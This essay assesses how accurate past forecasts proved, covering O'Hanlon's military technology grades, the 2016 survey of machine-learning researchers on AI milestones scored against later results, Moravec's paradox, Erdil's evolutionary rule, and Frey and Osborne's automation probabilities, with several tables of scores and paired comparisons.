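O'Hanlon overrated seven fields, mostly ones in which promising research didn't turn into widely used equipment. In 2000 scientists hoped that lasers would identify the molecules in a distant cloud of gas, and that detectors would match a pathogen's DNA against a database. By 2018 most deployed detectors still looked for one agent at a time, and a new American system for detecting pathogens needed up to 15 minutes to identify a fairly narrow range of them. Weapons that stop engines with microwaves existed, but soldiers still used lethal force in almost every situation. Looking at what is in the laboratory worked much better for large platforms. The F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine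 were already in development in 2000, and O'Hanlon admits that "predictions" is almost too grand a word for his grades in such fields.

Some of these direction errors may turn out to be timing errors. O'Hanlon expects lasers to reach their more important milestones as weapons between 2020 and 2040, and thinks much more radical changes in biological weapons may be coming. If he is right about biological weapons, the grade he gave them in 2000 was too early.

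### What the count of hits conceals

O'Hanlon's forecasts matched 19 of his 29 revised grades, or 66%. He doesn't compare this with a baseline. Someone who did no research and called all 29 technologies moderate would have matched 24, or 83%, but would have missed all three revolutionary fields, which are the ones a military planner most needs to know about. When large changes are rare, counting matches can give a high score to a forecast that never predicts one.

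If near misses get partial credit, with one point deducted for each grade of error, O'Hanlon loses ten points and the all-moderate forecast loses eight. A more sensible naive forecast would rate computer hardware and software as revolutionary, since the debate started from Moore's law, and everything else as moderate. It would match 26 grades, lose only four points and identify the same two revolutionary fields as O'Hanlon did, so by these measures his research on the other 27 fields made the forecast worse.

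O'Hanlon's forecasts look better when compared with those of his opponents, who claimed that many fields were starting to change as fast as computing. He denied this for 27 fields and later judged that he had been wrong about only one, robotics.

Shuffling the grades, as in the earlier tests, helps measure how well O'Hanlon predicted which fields would change most. Randomly reassigning his original grades among the 29 technologies produces an average of 16.5 matches with the revised grades, and about one reassignment in ten produces 19 or more. His result is better than a typical shuffle, but not by enough to rule out luck.

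The grades also imply an order, from the slowest fields to the fastest, and nearly all of O'Hanlon's skill at predicting it came from putting computers at the top and robotics near it. In 85 pairs of technologies, the two grades differed in both 2000 and 2018, and he correctly predicted which technology would advance more in 71. Excluding pairs with either of the two computing fields, he was right in only 19 of 33, and all 19 included robotics. The 14 he got wrong each paired radar or missiles with one of the seven fields he had overrated.

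### Robotics and cyber vulnerability

O'Hanlon admits to two main failures. He had expected high progress in robotics because of better computers, but he underestimated their effect. Processors and other components became small and cheap enough to put in many kinds of machine, and the combination achieved more than he had expected from studying each technology separately. In the wars that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American military wanted aircraft that could search for al-Qaida targets and attack them without risking a pilot. Drones were also less politically visible than the alternatives. By 2018 the Defense Department had about 20,000 unmanned vehicles of various types.

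O'Hanlon's second failure was that he didn't adequately anticipate how vulnerable computers would make the armed forces that relied on them, even though he correctly predicted revolutionary progress in computing. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that virtually no major American weapon system had computer systems that anyone could confidently vouch for. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. The table doesn't record the failure because the list had no row for cyber vulnerability, and the two computing rows still count as hits.

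He concludes that individual technologies are easier to forecast than the ways people combine them, and that the responses of large organisations are harder still. Military organisations responded inventively to the opportunity in robotics, where soldiers' lives depended on it, but they installed computers throughout their equipment with little thought for how an enemy might exploit them. A forecaster could not have predicted this difference from the physics or the laboratory research.

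Two cases picked out after the fact are limited evidence, but other parts of the retrospective support the point about combinations. The three fields O'Hanlon underrated all benefited from better computing. Satellite radar got better at tracking moving vehicles, largely because of improved algorithms, and new interceptor missiles could steer well enough to hit an incoming missile. But a forecaster who had raised every grade that depended on computers would have made new mistakes. Radios that hop between frequencies also gained from faster processors, yet O'Hanlon lowered his grade for radio communications to moderate, partly because worries about cyberattack and jamming had dampened enthusiasm.

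In his forecast for 2020 to 2040, O'Hanlon added ten categories, including offensive cyber operations, artificial intelligence and quantum computing. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, O'Hanlon (2022) gave cyber vulnerability its own heading and predicted that any military revolution before 2040 would come from digital technology. These additions fill a gap he already knew about. But he still grades each category separately, so the forecast could again miss an advance that depends on several of them together. Lists of AI capabilities have the same weakness if the danger comes from a combination, such as hacking skill and the ability to work unsupervised.

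### O'Hanlon as his own judge

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, "at the risk of provoking hecklers". He had chosen the categories and made the forecasts himself, and he judged the outcomes two years before the deadline. He did change a third of his grades, but seven of the ten changes were downward, which supports the book's main argument that most military technology was not undergoing a revolution.

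O'Hanlon's evidence also doesn't always fit the grades. Infrared detectors became up to 100 times more sensitive in twenty years, by one measure, yet their category stayed at moderate. Jet engines also stayed at moderate, although modern fighter engines might typically have twice the thrust of those a generation earlier. Missiles rose to high on broadly similar evidence, with air-to-air missiles reaching about 200 miles, compared with more than 100 for a model from the 1970s. If an outside judge raised infrared sensors and jet engines to high, O'Hanlon's forecasts would match 17 grades instead of 19, and the all-moderate forecast would match 22 instead of 24.

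The grade for robotics depends on how "revolutionary" is defined. Drones let armies do new things, but the retrospective also describes them as filling niches and generally not displacing older systems. Under the stricter definition, which requires old weapons to become obsolete, robotics might deserve only a grade of "high." O'Hanlon's original forecast would then have been right, leaving one failure instead of the two he admitted.

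### Kott and Perconti's test of existence

Kott and Perconti's study offers a partial outside check, because 33 of the forecasts it used came from O'Hanlon's book. The rest came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti arrived at their 81 statements by merging similar predictions and leaving out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with purely naval and air systems.

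Kott and Perconti tested whether each technology existed by 2020, not how widely armies used it. A forecast was entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into operation, even experimentally. The ten Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave special weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

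The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the statements scored at least 0.5. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) puts the accuracy at "76% or better", but adds that this depends on how one defines an accurate forecast. It also reports that 89% of the statements pointed to directions in which research had advanced and was still active. That is a weak test, because a technology that researchers pursue for decades without success could pass it.

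Forecasts about information technologies scored much higher than forecasts about physical ones. The 38 statements about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. If scores of 0.5 or more count as correct, 36 of the 38 were correct against 30 of the 43, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But some of the information forecasts were very easy, such as O'Hanlon's prediction that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. The worst category, weapons fired at visible targets, averaged 0.50, partly because some of its forecasts contradicted each other and could not all be right. O'Hanlon predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters put one on an aircraft.

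These results look better than O'Hanlon's 66% mainly because the question was easier. Kott and Perconti excluded military and political circumstances from their test, since an army may not deploy a working weapon until it needs it. That makes sense for studying technology alone, but it leaves out the organizational behavior that O'Hanlon found hardest to predict. For example, O'Hanlon lowered his grade for radio-frequency weapons because they were of little use in the field, whereas a forecast that a microwave weapon would exist belongs to a category that averaged 0.94 in Kott and Perconti's study.

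Their list is also evidence that the cyber problem could have been foreseen. Peters in 1991 and the think-tank analyst Michael Vickers in 1996 both predicted computer viruses that could destroy distant machines through a network, and Vickers also predicted attacks that would deceive an enemy's computers about where forces were. Kott and Perconti didn't count important technologies that all the forecasters missed, and they consider this omission a far more serious limitation than the vague wording.

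Their test covered what systems could do but not how well they did it. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) argues that performance may be easier to forecast in some ways. He compared weapons from medieval bows to modern tanks by the energy they could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of the system's mass. This measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Kott fitted the curve to past events, so it hasn't been tested as a forecast. It also combines many technologies, each of which took over as an older one stopped improving. Someone who extended the curve from 1900 might have estimated how powerful later weapons would be, but couldn't have used it to predict the invention of the tank.

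## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, ten years on

Kahn and Wiener set one deadline for all their innovations, and O'Hanlon set one for all his technologies. In 2016 a team from the research group AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale asked machine-learning researchers for a separate date for each of 32 tasks, from winning at poker to proving new theorems. By mid-2026, the date by which the researchers gave AI an even chance of success had passed for 28 of the tasks, so the survey allows an unusually direct test of whether experts can predict the order in which AI capabilities arrive.

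### How the researchers gave their dates

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Each person saw four tasks chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people estimated a date for each task.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the tasks, which often sets a demanding standard. The laundry task required a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The Go task required a program to beat the best players after practising on no more games than they had played. The champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo, the program that beat him, had practised on perhaps a hundred million.

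The survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could build the necessary system within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. This makes the forecasts hard to check, because a task that nobody has done may still have been feasible for years. For example, a lab that could beat the best humans at Angry Birds might have no reason to try. Scorers look for public achievements, so tasks of little commercial or scientific interest can seem to have become feasible later than they did.

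The answers also often depended on how the question was worded. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance of it being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents asked for years gave a median of ten years until AI had a 50% chance of being able to compose a Top 40 song, while those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 27.5% within ten years.

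Changing the wording of the question could reverse the predicted order. In the first version, respondents put the Go task (8.5 years) slightly ahead of assembling any LEGO set (10 years). In the second, they gave the LEGO task a 57.5% chance of being achieved within ten years and the Go task a 10% chance.

People also like round numbers. Under the first wording, the even-chance date for 15 of the 32 tasks was exactly ten years away, so the forecast doesn't put those tasks in any order.

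### Levermore's score in 2023

Patrick Levermore's scoring, used earlier to illustrate the shuffling test, covers only the first wording. In February 2023 he judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, with 90% confidence that the true number was between 7 and 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave it | 0.21 |
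| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled between tasks | 0.31 |

Because the shuffle worsened the score most, Levermore concluded, cautiously, that the researchers had some idea which areas would progress fastest.

But Levermore's single shuffle was unlucky, and the published table is detailed enough to work out the results of the other possible shuffles. The forecasts amounted to a 0% chance of success by the cut-off date for four tasks, 10% for 20, 50% for seven and 90% for one. The Brier score averaged over every possible reassignment of these chances is 0.27, the same as when every wait is made 1.5 times longer. About 5% of reassignments score at least as well as the real forecast, or 11% if chances below 10% count as 10%. When every wait is made 1.5 times shorter, the score calculated from the table is 0.25, not 0.29.

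The evidence about order is easier to see in simple counts than in Brier scores. Four of the eight tasks that the researchers gave at least a 50% chance had happened, compared with six of the other 24. The tasks they rated likelier did happen more often, but the difference depends on a few judgments about whether a task had happened.

Some of those verdicts could easily have gone the other way. A task with a forecast of 10% adds 0.81 to the total if it has happened and 0.01 if it hasn't, so changing that verdict moves the average over 32 tasks by 0.025. Levermore's first version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gave a score of 0.19. Levermore then reversed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in computer games. Only the second reversal changed the score, because the StarCraft forecast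 was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way.

### The 32 tasks and when they happened

The blogger Scott Alexander also scored the survey in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and gave a year for each task that AI had done. The table below combines those years with later results in mathematics. The forecast columns show the dates by which researchers gave each task an even chance of being done, in the 2016 survey and in a repeat in 2022. "Not by 2023" means that in early 2023 neither Levermore nor Alexander counted the task as done. An asterisk marks a disputed verdict.

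| Domain | Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Mathematics | Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026* |
| Coding | Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021* |
| Coding | Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022* |
| Language | Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
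| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Language | Give good answers to unsettled questions | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Language | Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2025 | 2023* |
| Language | Provide telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Language | Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
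| Language | Learn to translate a language from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | Not by 2023 |
| Language | Translate a newly discovered language using one bilingual text | 2036 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Language | Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Speech | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2027 | 2022* |
| Speech | Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
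| Images | Group pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Images | Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 2024 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Video | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021* |
| Music | Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Not by 2023 |
| Music | Imitate a particular artist | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
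| Games | Explain its moves to a layman | 2026 | 2031 | 2022* |
| Games | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Games | Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | 2025 | Not by 2023* |
| Games | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Games | Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 2024.5 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
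| Games | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Games | Match a novice at any new game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Robotics | Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Robotics | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Robotics | Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Science | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

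Alexander counted the essay task as done in 2023, but Levermore did not. Alexander dated the video and transcription tasks to 2021 and 2022 when scoring the first survey, but counted both as unfinished when scoring the second. The Python task specified a system given only a description of a sorted list and some examples, but language models had probably seen many sorting programs in training. Scorers also disagreed about whether a language model can satisfy the task of learning to sort.

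The researchers gave AI an even chance of doing 28 of the tasks by dates that have now passed. AI had done 11 of them by early 2023. If the researchers' probabilities were about right, it should have done at least three more by mid-2026, for a total of at least 14. It would be surprising if it had not, since the remaining 17 include translating as well as an untrained bilingual person and imitating a pop singer.

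### Mathematics competitions

The largest timing errors were in mathematics. The Putnam is a six-hour, 12-problem exam for undergraduates in North America. In December 2025, a proctor sent each half of the exam to the company Axiom just after students began it. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's system, AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time. The best of the 4,335 students scored 110 out of 120, and the median was 2, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) by the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest.

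AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so all 12 proofs should earn full marks. But if the time limit applies, only eight proofs count, and they are worth at most 80 points, well short of the best student's score. Grace and colleagues didn't set a time limit for this task, so 2025 is a reasonable date for it.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists other systems with similar results. Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12 problems, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. Numina-Lean-Agent used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and did not need one trained specially for proofs. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Baudart and Lelarge gave tools for Rocq, another proof-checking language, to a later version of Claude, which proved 10 of the 12. They point out that the model's training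 data ended in May 2025, months before anyone published solutions.

AI progressed quickly in competition mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, it reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 and the gold-medal standard in 2025. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from early 2025 solved three problems from a collection of 672 past Putnam problems, with one attempt at each. By January 2026, the best system had solved 668 of them, at an average cost of $68 per problem. In November 2026, Bradford wrote in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026) that there was "a solid argument that AI has solved the IMO".

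The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the Putnam milestone by 2051 and a 10% chance by 2031. AI reached it about five years before the 10% date. Their 10% date for top theorems was earlier, 2026, which is odd because a machine that routinely proves publishable theorems ought to do well in an undergraduate contest. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the inconsistency.

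The date for top theorems is less certain, because the task required AI to work routinely and autonomously and to come up with the theorems itself. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted proofs from Axiom's system by May 2026, but that people had written the articles. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that evaluates AI on research mathematics, tested five systems on ten research problems. The best system solved nine without human help, but the organisers supplied the problems. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions that month. AI was therefore proving many research-level theorems in 2026, and the dispute is mostly about whether AI or people chose them.

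### Robots and games

Robots had not done any of the three tasks by early 2023. Levermore concluded that robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, but only the laundry task was due by then. The forecasts for the LEGO and race tasks did not reach a 50% chance until 2026, so those tasks were not yet overdue.

Robots may have managed some of these tasks since, but the wording makes that hard to judge from a demonstration. A video of a robot folding shirts doesn't show that it meets the laundry task's requirements unless it folds as fast as a store employee. The LEGO robot must assemble any set using non-specialised hardware, and the race is on city streets against the fastest human runners.

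There is more evidence that game playing ran late. Four game tasks were due by early 2023, but AI had achieved only the poker task. The extreme case was Angry Birds, which the researchers expected within four years and were 90% confident that AI would win within six. Under the other wording, they gave it a 90% chance within ten years, the highest of any task. But the definition of "feasible" matters a great deal here, because a well-funded lab had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds once language models became the field's main focus. The delay may reflect labs' priorities more than their abilities.

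One of the remaining game tasks, matching a novice at a new game within ten minutes, may now be feasible. ARC-AGI-3, a test that began in March 2026, places an AI agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test setup. The test resembles the game task, but the game task covers any computer game, including difficult ones, and limits the practice time.

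### Counting the pairs

We can test much of the predicted order without knowing what later happened to the "not by 2023" tasks. The 11 tasks done by early 2023 all came before the 21 that were not, including the two in mathematics, so we know the order of 231 pairs. We count a pair as right if the task that came first also had the earlier even-chance date, and as tied if the dates were the same.

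| Tasks done by 2023 | Forecast wait | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 3 years | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping pictures | 4.5 years | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorting, factoid questions | 5 years | 36 | 2 | 4 |
| History essay | 7 years | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| The other six | 10 years | 24 | 48 | 54 |
| Total | | 116 | 56 | 59 |

The 11 finished tasks also form 37 pairs of tasks finished in different years. The researchers ordered 19 of these pairs correctly and 10 incorrectly, and tied the other eight. They also correctly put the Putnam before top theorems. In total, they ordered 136 pairs correctly and 66 incorrectly. Excluding ties, that is 67% correct, compared with about half for guessing.

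The result doesn't depend much on the wording of the question. Ranking the tasks by their ten-year probabilities under the second wording gets 142 of the same 231 pairs right and 64 wrong, or 69% right among those 206.

Some of this success was easy, however, because almost anyone would have put a bestselling novel, top theorems, the Putnam and the translation of a newly discovered language near the end of the list. Without these four tasks, the researchers' share of correct pairs under the first wording falls to 58%. For the 13 tasks with dates in the table, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders is 0.59, with tied tasks given their average rank, but it falls to 0.27 without the two mathematics tasks. Both correlations overstate the researchers' accuracy, because they leave out tasks, such as Angry Birds, that the researchers expected early but that didn't arrive.

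The two mathematics tasks could still change the result in either direction. They form 38 pairs with the 19 tasks that have no date, and the researchers expected mathematics to come second in every pair. The share of correct pairs would rise to about 73% if AI had done all 19 tasks before the Putnam in December 2025, and fall to 57% if it still hasn't done any of them. The researchers were wrong by decades about when AI would master mathematics, but how badly they misplaced it in the order depends on whether AI did tasks like laundry and LEGO first.

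### Which fields came early

Mathematics milestones arrived earliest relative to the survey's forecasts. AI reached the Putnam competition milestone 26 years before the year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance. It reached the milestone of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals 40 years early, if 2026 is the right year for that one. One possible reason is that computers can check formal proofs automatically.

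AI did six other tasks four or five years earlier than the researchers had predicted: writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering unsettled questions, transcribing speech, showing a scene from a new angle and explaining moves in games. The researchers had predicted exactly ten years for each of these, and for nine other tasks that AI had not done by 2023. In 2016 they apparently saw little difference between answering questions about home insurance and assembling LEGO, since both looked hard but possible.

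Not every language task arrived early. Factoid questions came a year late, the essay arrived on time if one accepts Alexander's verdict, and telephone banking had not arrived by its forecast date. Tasks in the same domain can differ greatly in difficulty, and solving a customer's unusual banking problem takes more than producing fluent sentences.

The list of 32 tasks also omits changing people's minds and working for days without supervision, two of the capabilities that matter most for alignment. Even a perfect ordering of the tasks would therefore have given no information about when to expect either capability.

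### The same tasks in 2022 and 2023

The team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents. They kept all 32 tasks, including those that AI had already done. Alexander calculated that the even-chance date for the median task slipped by three years over the six years between the surveys. But the dates for three tasks moved sharply earlier, by 29 years for top theorems, 24 for the Putnam and 14 for the bestseller.

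The new dates were often badly wrong. The 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. Alexander's judges thought that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, could do five of the tasks. Respondents had expected these to take another four to ten years.

Alexander suggests that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, such as three years for something easy and ten for something harder, whatever the current year. Forecasts made this way in 2016 would have looked prescient, because the medium-difficulty tasks arrived in about six years, but the same method would have looked foolish in 2022. If Alexander is right, the good average timing in 2016 was partly luck. The predicted order could still be informative, because respondents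 can judge which of two tasks is harder without knowing how fast the field is moving.

Alexander found that respondents in 2022 also ordered the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected a task and whether it happened. They do better when pairs are counted. With the 2022 dates, 123 of the 231 pairs are right, 45 are wrong and 63 are tied, so respondents got 73% of the untied pairs right, slightly better than the 67% (116 of 172) for the same pairs in 2016. The many ties help to explain the low correlation, since 11 of the 21 unfinished tasks had the same date, 2027. But the 2022 result is less impressive because AI had already done several of the tasks, and anyone following the field closely should have put those first.

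A third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier than in 2022 and 11 moved later. On average, the dates moved one year earlier, which is a small shift given that ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys. Of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey, 15 still had later dates than in 2016.

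The respondents changed their minds most about writing. When asked for a number of years, they predicted that AI would write a bestseller about six years sooner than before, and answer unsettled questions about five years sooner. Their estimate for proving top theorems hardly changed. It was 22 years in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), longer than the 17 years for a robot to install the wiring in a new house. The respondents also expected robots to fold laundry and assemble LEGO before AI matched the best Putnam entrants, which AI did about two years after the survey.

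## Rules for which tasks machines learn first

The researchers in the 2016 survey estimated a separate date for each task, and they expected robots to fold laundry about thirty years before AI matched the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Other forecasters have proposed a general rule about which kinds of task machines will learn first. A rule can cover tasks that nobody thought to list, but its accuracy is harder to judge because someone has to decide what it implies for each task, often after the outcome is known.

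### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, choosing a move is easier than physically moving the piece, as Narayanan (2026) notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

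Moravec's explanation was that animals have been perceiving and moving for far longer than people have been reasoning, so natural selection has had much more time to refine those skills. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" (quoted in You On AI's *Moravec's Paradox*) and believed that it works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. He expected machines to master perception too, but later than reasoning, once computers were powerful enough.

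Part of Moravec's paradox described what had already happened, since programs were playing checkers well before 1988. Its actual forecast, that perception and movement would come late, has a mixed record. Applying the paradox to the 2016 survey would have moved the mathematics forecasts earlier and reduced the survey's largest timing errors. But AI could group pictures of unfamiliar objects by 2021, four years before it matched the best Putnam entrants. Computers mastered arithmetic and board games first, then much of vision and language, and only then research mathematics, so a forecaster in 1988 who used the paradox to put research mathematics before recognising a cat would have got the order wrong.

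Critics doubt that Moravec's paradox was ever a sound generalisation. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues that how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines are poorly aligned rather than opposite, so forecasters learn very little from knowing that people find a task easy. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging from whatever examples come to mind. People remember a machine that multiplies huge numbers but can't pick up a cup, and they rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, calls the paradox neither true nor useful. According to the summary of his view in the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the paradox reflects AI technologists' values more than facts.

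### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, tried to turn the paradox into a usable rule in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil starts from the size of the brain, which has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing these at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. The genome is therefore too small to contain the brain's knowledge, so evolution could only have shaped the brain's architecture, basic instincts and learning algorithm.

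Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, or between 10²³ and 10²⁵ over the billion seconds or so before a person turns 30. Leading AI systems already matched or exceeded this in training, and they learned from far more data than any person sees. Erdil reasons that if people still do better at some task, the brain must have a better algorithm for it. Evolution is most likely to have produced such an algorithm if the skill is very old and being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while mathematical research meets neither.

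On this account, how strongly evolution selected for an ability matters as well as how old it is. Basic communication is old, but Erdil thinks it came under little selection until humans developed culture, because communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions do it badly.

He also suggests estimating how strongly evolution has refined a skill by comparing the best people with typical people who have had the same amount of training. Strong selection leaves little variation, so a large gap suggests that selection was weak and that AI will learn the task early. This would also explain why the paradox seems strange. People judge a task to be hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, as in chess, and easy when nearly everyone does it well, as in walking.

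From this Erdil predicted that AI would take over some kinds of work, at least in part, earlier than others:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- large parts of senior management that people can do remotely

He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He didn't treat all in-person work as hard to automate, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity.

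The mathematics prediction has done well. AI solved all 12 Putnam problems a year after Erdil published it, and was proving many research-level theorems in 2026. But some evidence for it was already available, because AI had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Evolution may also not be why robots lag. Nobody has a collection of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet, so a forecaster who looked only at the available data would also have expected language before plumbing. Erdil includes data in his rule, which makes it more plausible but harder to test, because data can explain cases where evolutionary age gives the wrong answer.

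Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025) uses the rule to argue against forecasting from what AI can already do. It reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, all prominent by 2025. Erdil accepts that extending trends works for tasks AI can already do passably. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from what we know about the brain.

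Erdil's estimate of dates is much less reliable than his estimate of order. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10% or more by assuming that the computation needed to discover good enough algorithms could be anything from what people had already used to 10⁴⁵ operations, a range of at least 15 factors of ten, with each factor equally likely. The predicted order doesn't depend on that assumption, so he could be wrong about the overall pace by decades and still be right that machines will learn mathematicians' work before plumbers'.

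### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that didn't hit one of three bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home. The second was creative intelligence, because nobody could define what makes an idea valuable precisely enough to program it. The third was social intelligence, which includes negotiating, persuading and caring for people. They expected computers to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion.

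To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the job descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces), two concerned creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concerned social skill (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others). They trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to predict the labels from the ratings. The model gives each occupation a hidden score, *f*, and assumes that occupations with similar ratings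 have similar scores. It converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of −3 gives about 5%. For an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones, the probability moves towards 50%.

Because the model smooths over the labels, its predictions can contradict them. Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% probability of automation. They had labelled surveyors as automatable, but the model gave them 38%. Frey and Osborne regarded this as a strength, since the model could correct mistaken labels.

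They tested the model by training it on half of the 70 labels and predicting the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler model. This shows that their judgments were consistent with the nine ratings, but in 2013 nobody could check against events whether the judgments were right.

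Occupations with a high probability of automation required more manual dexterity than those with a low probability, with average ratings of 36 and 22. One would expect the reverse if manipulation were a bottleneck. The likely explanation is that many manual jobs need little creativity or social skill, and the model gave those more weight. Watch repairers and hand sewers both had a 99% probability of automation, although their work depends on fine finger control.

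### How the ranking has aged

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, which they thought computers could take over "perhaps over the next decade or two". They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest coming first, which makes the study a forecast of order. The table compares some of its figures with later assessments, including Frey and Osborne's own.

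| Occupation | 2013 probability | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Frey and Osborne still expected the job to vanish |
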